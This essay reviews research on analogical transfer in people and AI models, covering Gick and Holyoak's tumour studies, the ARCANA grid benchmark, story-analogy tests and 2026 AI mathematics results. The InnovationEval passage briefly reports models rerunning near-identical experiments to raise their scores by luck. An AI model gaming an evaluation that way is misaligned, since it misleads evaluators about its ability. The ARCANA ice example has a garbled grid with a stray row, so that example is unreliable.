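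Of these 21 students, 81% suggested using several weak lasers, compared with 10% of students whose textbooks didn't cover the tumour problem. The results imply that 17 of the 18 students who had learned the solution transferred it. This is good evidence that people can transfer an idea after a delay and without a hint. But a laser is much more like an X-ray than an army is, so the results don't show how often people transfer ideas between distant domains.

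The lightbulb example came from an apparent case of spontaneous transfer. In one of the 1980 experiments, a student solved the tumour problem and said he had been thinking of an advertisement about mending lightbulb filaments with lasers. He had also read the fortress story, so Gick and Holyoak couldn't tell which had given him the idea.

Christensen and Schunn (2005) reversed the usual order by showing people the helpful analogy after they had got stuck on a problem. People who hadn't been told about the connection still did better than their own baseline. Gick and Holyoak had tried a similar order and found no advantage over presenting the analogous story first.

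Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) conclude in *Reviving inert knowledge* that people sometimes transfer ideas between distant domains without help, but that surface features usually determine what comes to mind. Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity in Humans*. People read about a hawk that stops a hunter's attacks by giving him some of her feathers. Later, a story about an eagle and a sportsman was more likely to remind them of the hawk story than one about a small country that stops a neighbour's missile attacks by offering to sell it computers. Yet they judged the story about the countries to be the better match for the hawk story.

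Expertise changes which similarities people notice. Liu and colleagues also describe a study that asked people to complete "a floating balloon is like …". Novices tended to name other things in the air, such as a kite, while expert geoscientists mostly named things that rise for the same reason, such as warm water in a cold sea. A rate of far transfer for people in general may therefore mean little, much as Barnett and Ceci argued about effect sizes.

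### Could a model have the idea and fail to notice it?

These experiments give a reason not to read too much into a model's failures. According to Holyoak and Koh, about 30% of people in a typical experiment solve the tumour problem after reading the fortress story, and about 75% solve it once they get the hint. Out of 100 people, then, 70 fail without the hint, but 45 of those 70 (64%) would succeed with it, so their failure doesn't show that they were unable to make the analogy. Likewise, a model that fails to use something it has learned might have the abstraction but fail to apply it without a hint.

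Telling a model which source to use can show why it failed to transfer an idea, as it did for people. If the model then succeeds, it had trouble noticing that the source was relevant. If it still fails, it has trouble mapping the source to the target or carrying out the solution.

The objection doesn't apply to most tests of models, because the model is given the source and told to use it. In the letter-string problems, for example, GPT-4's errors with shuffled alphabets can't have come from failing to notice that *abc* was relevant, although they might still have come from miscounting.

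To match Gick and Holyoak's experiment more closely, researchers would hide a newly written story among several others, pose the matching problem much later in the conversation, and test the model both with and without the hint. The tumour problem would be useless for this, since textbooks have explained it for decades and a large language model very probably knows the answer.

Someone with a new problem usually doesn't know which source would help, so a model that needs the hint to notice it will be much less useful than its score with the hint suggests.

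### ARCANA

The benchmark *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) contains 200 tasks in the format of ARC's grid puzzles, most of them based on real objects or physical phenomena, such as pulleys, tides, candles and cats. Solvers see three to five examples but no description of what they depict, so they must find the source of the analogy themselves.

One task is about melting ice. Here is an invented, smaller version, where I is ice, H is hot water, C is cold water and a dot is an empty cell:

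```
Example 1              Example 2              Test
. I I .     . . . .    . I I .     . I I .    I I .
. I I .  →  C C C C    . I I .  →  . I I .    I I .
H H H H     C C C C    C C C C     C C C C    I I .  →  ?
```

H H H
```

Ice melts only if it touches hot water. The ice and the hot water then both become cold water, which settles with a flat surface, and the number of cells stays the same. In the first example, 4 cells of ice and 4 of hot water make 8 of cold water, or two full rows. In the test, 6 + 3 = 9, which makes three rows:

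```
. . .
C C C
C C C
C C C
```

A solver who noticed only that the water rose by one row in the first example would fill two rows and get the test wrong. Thinking of melting ice makes the right rule easier to find, but the solver has to ignore some real physics. For example, ice shrinks slightly when it melts, which Chen and colleagues deliberately left out.

The human participants were 80 undergraduates, who each had one attempt at a task, and at least six people tried each task. Each model made 12 attempts, with different prompts and with the grids shown as either numbers or images, and got credit if any attempt succeeded. The last column also includes answers that reflect the right rule but have one or two wrong cells.

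| | Attempts | Exactly right | With small slips allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 1 | 58.4% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12 | 48.3% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 29.2% | 43.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 12 | 18.7% | 24.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 | 7.2% | 8.6% |

The models did worse than people despite having 12 times as many attempts. A fairer comparison might use the share of tasks that at least two people solved, which was 93.5% without allowing for slips. But people had up to 120 hours and a drawing tool that could copy and flip shapes, while the models ran with their default amount of reasoning. These defaults vary, which may partly explain Claude's very low score. The developers have since replaced all four models, and the paper gives no results for their successors.

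Chen and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their benchmark. One task represents Kepler's second law, under which the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The grid can't properly show an ellipse or most sloping lines, and only one of the six people who tried the task solved it. Chen and colleagues call it experimental and a little "far-fetched". Eight of the 200 tasks were each solved by fewer than two people, even with small slips allowed, but they were kept in the benchmark. One author also marked every answer by hand and decided what counted as a small slip. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this could have introduced bias, and say that doubtful answers were marked as wrong.

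They also accept that someone could solve the Kepler task by noticing that the number of purple cells stays constant, without thinking of planets. Someone could similarly solve the ice task by counting. A correct grid therefore doesn't prove that the solver transferred anything from the real world. People who named a suitable object or phenomenon were much more likely to get the grid right, but this could be partly because both the object and the answer are easier to find in easier tasks.

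Some of ARCANA's results suggest where the models went wrong, though it has no condition in which all the models learn what each task depicts. On the pulley tasks, Gemini always recognised a pulley and got 67% of the answers right, while GPT-5.2 never recognised one and got none right. GPT-5.2 seems to have failed because it didn't notice the pulleys, but there were few pulley tasks.

None of the models solved the candle task, while five out of six people did if we allow small slips. Chen and colleagues told a system built from Gemini and GPT-5.2 what the task showed, but even with the right source, the system had difficulty applying it. Some of the programs it wrote fitted every example and still failed the test, for instance by deleting part of a candle. It solved the task only after checking and revising its programs.

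The same system solved 9 of 17 tasks that the authors chose mostly for their difficulty. It proposes several possible sources before writing any code, so being better at noticing useful ones may have helped. But it also tests its programs and learns from their errors, and the experiment doesn't show how much each part contributed.

### Stories that look alike

Story tests supply the source story, so they measure whether people or models can apply an analogy rather than notice one, and they can include a tempting wrong answer. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) used 18 items from a 1993 study. In one, a head teacher raises his own salary but refuses to raise the teachers' pay, and an angry teacher sets fire to his office. Two other stories are about a sailor who wants time on land and a captain who takes a holiday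 while the crew stays on the ship. The sailor blows up the captain's cabin in both, but in one he does it for revenge, and in the other he does it out of impatience and the crew has to stay behind to repair the damage. Only the revenge version has the same causes as the story about the teacher.

People chose correctly 84.7% of the time. When the models had to answer at once, GPT-4o got 82.3% and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 got 85.4%. Their scores rose to 88.5% and 91.5% when they first wrote notes comparing the stories. Inani and colleagues call these notes self-generated hints, but they are closer to written reasoning than to Gick and Holyoak's hint, because nobody told the models anything new.

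Those scores are weaker evidence of abstraction than they seem. BERT, a much older and smaller language model, got 78% when the researchers used it only to measure which story's text was more similar to the source. The wording or order of the stories evidently reveals many of the answers. The models may also have trained on the stories, which have been in print since 1993 and are in a public repository.

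In the same study that found GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first, Lewis and Mitchell reworded the right answer so that it looked less like the source. Inani and colleagues report that this lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%. Surface similarity had helped both, but it helped GPT-4 more.

A larger set of items separates the two kinds of similarity more clearly. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on 1,096 items built around proverbs. In one item, the source story is about trouble at work that ends in a reward. The wrong answer is also about work but ends in a rejection, and the right answer is about a break-up. A solver who matches the stories by subject will choose the wrong answer.

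Each item had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 79% when the right answer resembled the source on the surface and 42% when it came from a different domain. Llama-3.1-8B scored 75% and 41%. The scores below chance suggest that surface similarity misled the models. Reasoning didn't reliably help, since Qwen scored 52% on both kinds of item without it.

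Khojasteh and colleagues then had the models rewrite each event in general terms, so that "Johnny had too many projects" became "tasks workload" with the label "struggle". A separate program matched the events, much as the Structure-Mapping Engine matches statements. The rewriting raised the program's score on distant analogies from 24%, using Qwen's list of events, to as much as 47%, which was still no better than guessing. Both models are tiny compared with the leading ones, so the results are weak evidence of what the leading models can do.

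### Pickles, cacti and new products

Liu and colleagues reached a more favourable view of models by asking for ideas instead of answers. They paired everyday products with random sources, such as a car with a pickle, and asked for a new feature of the product inspired by a property of the source. People produced 700 ideas, and seven models produced another 700. The models were GPT-4o and o3 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, and three models whose weights anyone can download (Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3).

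The first author scored all 1,400 ideas by hand from 1 to 5. An idea got 1 if it copied only the look or feel of the source, and 5 if it carried over a mechanism or a way of organising something without any surface resemblance. People's ideas mostly scored low and the models' mostly scored high. Asked for a pickle-inspired car, many people suggested bumpy green paint, while a model suggested tiny capsules of brine that would seal scratches. For a cactus-inspired backpack, people suggested thorns to deter thieves, and a model suggested spines that collect drinking water from the air.

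After o3 had rewritten all the ideas in a similar style, about a thousand other people rated them for originality, usefulness and other qualities. Most of the models' ideas seemed more original than people's. Among people's ideas, those that carried over more structure also tended to seem more useful. The structure scores depend on one person's judgement, and these ratings don't check them. That judgement can be debatable, as with the thorny backpack, since deterring attackers is arguably what a cactus's spines are for.

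The models may also have recalled some of their ideas rather than worked them out, since engineers have already made self-healing coatings and materials that collect water the way cacti do. An open-ended task lets a model choose whichever property it knows most about, whereas ARCANA requires it to find one particular rule and apply it exactly. This may be why models looked better than people on the open-ended task and worse on ARCANA.

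The difference could also come from habit. When Liu and colleagues told several models to answer like a lazy person, the models gave shorter ideas but still carried over mechanisms. When told to answer like an artist who notices how things look, they suggested the pickle-green cars. The models could evidently carry over either mechanisms or appearances, and people may be able to as well, since nobody had asked them for a mechanism. Asking them for one, like Gick and Holyoak's hint, would show whether people can't carry over structure from a pickle or just don't think to.

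## Do transfer tests predict success on new problems elsewhere?

Few people need a model to recolour grids or continue a string of symbols, so transfer tests that use these tasks matter in practice if their scores predict how well models do on other tasks. Psychologists call this property predictive validity. An entrance exam has it, for example, if applicants with higher marks go on to do better in their courses.

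No published study seems to properly measure whether performance on letter strings or ARC puzzles predicts success on new problems elsewhere. Researchers have measured how scores on different benchmarks correlate, and have used other methods to try to predict results on unfamiliar tasks. Models have also begun to solve problems whose answers nobody knew.

### What a study would need

A researcher would give a transfer test to many models and compare the scores with the models' results on other tasks. Those tasks should be new to the models, because otherwise broad training could raise both sets of scores without any transfer. The transfer test also has to predict those results better than a simpler measure, such as each model's average on ordinary benchmarks. If newer models are better at nearly everything, both ARC scores and release dates will predict success at bookkeeping.

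The tasks should also resemble the work people care about. Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) gave models jobs that the research group Epoch AI does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standards Epoch expects of people. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that benchmark scores may not reflect how well models do such work, partly because designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and companies sometimes train models for the test.

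### Scores that rise together

Epoch AI compared the model rankings from about 15 benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, similarly found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive.

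These figures partly reflect the range of models tested. A model from 2019 will score below one from 2025 on almost any test, so a benchmark that covers both will give rankings similar to those of many others. Some pairs of benchmarks also had only five models in common.

Epoch AI combines 59 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, into a single index of general capability. Some agreement between ARC and the index is therefore expected, because ARC scores are part of the index. Finding out what ARC adds would require recalculating the index without it.

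A correlation of 0.73 between a transfer test and some other task could come entirely from general capability. Let T be the transfer score, Y the result on the other task and G a general score. The partial correlation measures how far T and Y still move together among models with the same G:

r(T, Y | G) = [r(T, Y) − r(T, G) · r(Y, G)] / √[(1 − r(T, G)²)(1 − r(Y, G)²)]

Suppose r(T, Y) is 0.73 and both T and Y have a correlation of 0.85 with G. Then the partial correlation is

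(0.73 − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²) ≈ 0.03

and the transfer test adds practically nothing. If the two correlations with G were 0.70 instead, the result would be 0.47, and the test would be well worth having. The same 0.73 fits both cases.

A combined score also seems to predict better than most single benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI's researchers used combined capability scores to fit results from METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete. The combined score explained more of the variation in METR's results than the median individual benchmark, which explained 62%. A few benchmarks did better than the combined score, but each shared at most 13 models with METR, so their advantage could easily be luck.

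### Predicting from what a task demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 test items from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, following written criteria. Each scale measures one kind of demand on the solver, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or understanding other people's beliefs, from 0 (no demand) to "5 or more". On a sample of items, GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with a consensus of five people (average rank correlation 0.86).

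The ratings let researchers separate a model's ability from its score on a particular mix of items. Its ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items where no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of the natural-science items right and had an ability of 4.3. Repeating the hardest items hundreds of times would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

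Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the item demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. To make the actual predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier for each of 15 language models, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

On familiar kinds of item, this method distinguished a model's successes from its failures about as well as the best alternatives did, and its probabilities were more accurate. On tasks and benchmarks that the classifier hadn't trained on, it did substantially better than predictors based on the text of the items. This is probably the best evidence so far that a model's results on unfamiliar tasks are predictable.

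However, the tasks were new to the classifier but may have been familiar to the language model. One scale, atypicality, rates how unlikely an item is to have appeared in textbooks, tests or online, but the ratings are GPT-4o's estimates and don't come from a search of training data.

The method also doesn't show how much abstraction contributes. One scale covers analogical reasoning, mapping relationships between domains, and learning new concepts. Its ratings correlated above 0.8 with those for logical reasoning and for monitoring one's own thinking, and no other pair of scales correlated that strongly. Removing it might therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, because the other scales would supply much of the same information. Items that demand a lot of abstraction but little logic would help to separate the two, and letter strings in an invented alphabet might be a good source. A later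 paper, *Scales++* (2025), uses the ratings to choose small sets of items that make testing cheaper.

### Number theory carried into geometry

The strongest examples of models solving new problems come from mathematics. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model used number theory to disprove the unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in geometry. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains the proof and discusses how original it was.

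The question is how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance. With a spacing of 1/5, it has 12, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* points out. A point *a* steps across and *b* steps up is one unit away if a² + b² = 25, which has 12 solutions in whole numbers:

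(±5, 0), (0, ±5), (±3, ±4), (±4, ±3)

A spacing of 1/65 gives 36. Paul Erdős, who raised the problem in 1946, used finer and finer grids to get about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where *c* is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured the same for any arrangement. The model found arrangements whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. That amount is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues, but any fixed amount refutes the conjecture.

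Treating each grid point as a number *a* + *b*i, where i is the square root of −1, connects the problem to number theory. Erdős's extra neighbours come from primes such as 5 and 13, which split into smaller factors in this number system. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Using more primes gives more neighbours. The model instead kept the primes fixed and moved through an endless series of larger number systems. The same primes split into more and more factors in these systems, so the number of possible unit steps grows exponentially. Projecting the points back onto the plane keeps those steps one unit long. Existing theorems in algebraic number theory guarantee that suitable number systems exist.

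The model transferred ideas from one field to another without being told which field to use. OpenAI says specialists knew these ideas well but were surprised that they mattered for distances on a plane. Such a success is stronger evidence of generalisation than a good score on a puzzle that supplies the source, because people often fail to notice a useful source by themselves.

It is less clear how far removed the ideas were from the original problem. Erdős's own grid could already be interpreted using number theory, and earlier mathematicians had used the same infinite sequence of number systems to build codes and pack spheres. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

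But experts had missed it. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, explains that the most natural generalisation, which uses one larger number system at a time, always gives the same result as Erdős's grid. Those results give no reason to try a whole series of systems. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and thought of using ever larger systems, but found the idea daunting and made no progress. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right group of experts would have found the answer if someone had asked them to look for a counterexample, though they would have had no particular reason to try. If she is right, much of the difficulty was in noticing what to attempt, as in Gick and Holyoak's experiments.

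Timothy Gowers suggests measuring this difficulty by the length of the shortest list of hints from which an expert could reconstruct the proof. The first hint might be "look for a counterexample", and a later one "try a sequence of number systems". He guesses that this proof needs fairly few hints. The measure might be a useful estimate of how distant a transfer the proof requires, but it depends on which expert receives the hints, and a short hint can still be very surprising.

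The model may also have succeeded partly by trying many ideas. Its written reasoning covered ideas from many areas of mathematics before it settled on this one. Finding an analogy by trying many possible sources is less impressive than thinking of the right one at once, but the model still had to pick out the promising idea and make it work.

### The October results

In October 2026, OpenAI published solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to an unreleased model. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from one prompt to a single agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions (about 234 problems, or 6% of the 4,000) and another 27% settled special cases. In May, Gowers had been relieved that the model found a counterexample rather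 than a proof, since a lucky search might find a counterexample without deep insight. Only 21% of the October results were counterexamples.

Nobody could have memorised the answers, so this evidence doesn't have the contamination problem that affects public benchmarks. But a proof can be new and still use a method from its own field. In some of the proofs, mathematicians can say roughly where the main idea came from:

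- **The zeta function.** The model proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the primes are spaced. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper introduces a new method for sieving numbers, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. This looks like recombination within a field.
- **Equations with solutions in fractions.** Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide whether every equation of a certain kind has a solution in whole numbers. The obvious way to carry that result over to fractions was to define the whole numbers among the fractions with a certain type of formula. Nobody managed to do so, and the model's proof avoids the need for it.
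- **The Unique Games Conjecture.** This implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, says the proof uses a completely new kind of code, unlike the ones researchers already had.

The third proof is the best evidence of something beyond recombination, but Moshkovitz's assessment of it was a first impression, given the night after the release. She also found the paper almost unreadable and many of its citations irrelevant. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), who are organising a project to improve the papers, say in *oai-math-revised* that the citations can also be incomplete. Until mathematicians work through the proofs, it will often be hard to tell an invented technique from a borrowed one.

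New results don't always need new ideas. Since August, people using AI have raised the record for rank, a property of elliptic curves, from 29 to 32. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that all the new curves came from a technique Noam Elkies developed in 2006. People searched about ten billion billion curves, and one of the mathematicians involved saw no sign that anyone, human or computer, had a new method.

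None of this measures how well transfer tests predict success on new problems. That would require several models with known transfer scores to attempt the same problems, and the October results come from one model.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval requires a model to invent a way of training AI systems, without internet access, and compares the result with a recent method that people invented. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first trial. The human method, called SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen SDPO, and each could use 3,000 GPU hours.

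On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing method. But it also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after accounting for this. Even that gain seems to have come from copying techniques Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs, which gave them more chances to get a higher score by luck.

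The low scores can't all come from a lack of new ideas. Newer models that had probably trained on the SDPO paper still did worse than the original, and so did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text. A model that fails even when given the idea has trouble carrying out experiments. The trial also involved only one invention and two models. Prime Intellect similarly found no fundamentally new method in its own test of automated research, although the models differed widely in how well they chose, ran and interpreted experiments.

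The mathematics result and the training result aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's model made progress on about 9% of a large set of problems, while the 15% is a share of the possible gain on a single problem. A mathematician can also check an argument by reasoning alone, whereas testing a new training method takes expensive experiments with noisy results. GPT-6 Astra did far better than Sol on ARC-AGI-3 and also got the highest score on InnovationEval. This might have been slight evidence that transfer tests predict success elsewhere, but Astra had evidently memorised SDPO and built its method from part of it.

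### Would a transfer test add anything to a general score?

One argument against relying on transfer tests to predict success elsewhere is that the same models tend to lead on most benchmarks, and a score combining many tests is less noisy than a score on one. ARC scores haven't reliably predicted results even on other versions of ARC, since Gemini models that did fairly well on the second version almost completely failed the third. Boglioni and colleagues also found no consistent relation between outside tests in their experiments.

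The argument that transfer tests predict success elsewhere starts from the differences between models that a general score leaves out. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the single combination of benchmarks that best captures the differences between models accounts for only about half the variance in scores. Much of the rest looks like noise. The next combination was barely distinguishable from chance. It mostly separated OpenAI's models from Claude models, which were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics.

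Epoch AI offers two explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives all the scores. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but companies work on all of them at once. Existing benchmark results would look much the same in either world, so Epoch AI suggests trying an unusual test that no model has trained on and checking whether its scores follow the same pattern. ARC's original purpose was similar, though outsiders can't be sure what is unusual to a model without knowing its training data.

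If one general ability explained performance on every task, a transfer test would only repeat the general score. If every skill were separate, it would measure one more skill and predict nothing else. The test would be most useful if models have a general ability to handle unfamiliar problems but ordinary scores mix it with the effects of broad training. This last case seems the most plausible, because models sometimes carry ideas between fields but training gains often stay close to the tasks the models trained on. Even so, it doesn't follow that ARC measures that general ability.

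ARC Prize's fourth version could provide a test. Researchers could record each model's score before companies can practise, calculate a general score without any ARC results, and see which better predicts performance on tasks written later. They would need many more models than such comparisons usually have. A partial correlation would have to exceed about 0.57 to be distinguishable from chance with 13 models, but only about 0.2 with 100. The threshold for 100 would be higher in practice if many came from the same company, because such models are too alike to count as independent samples.
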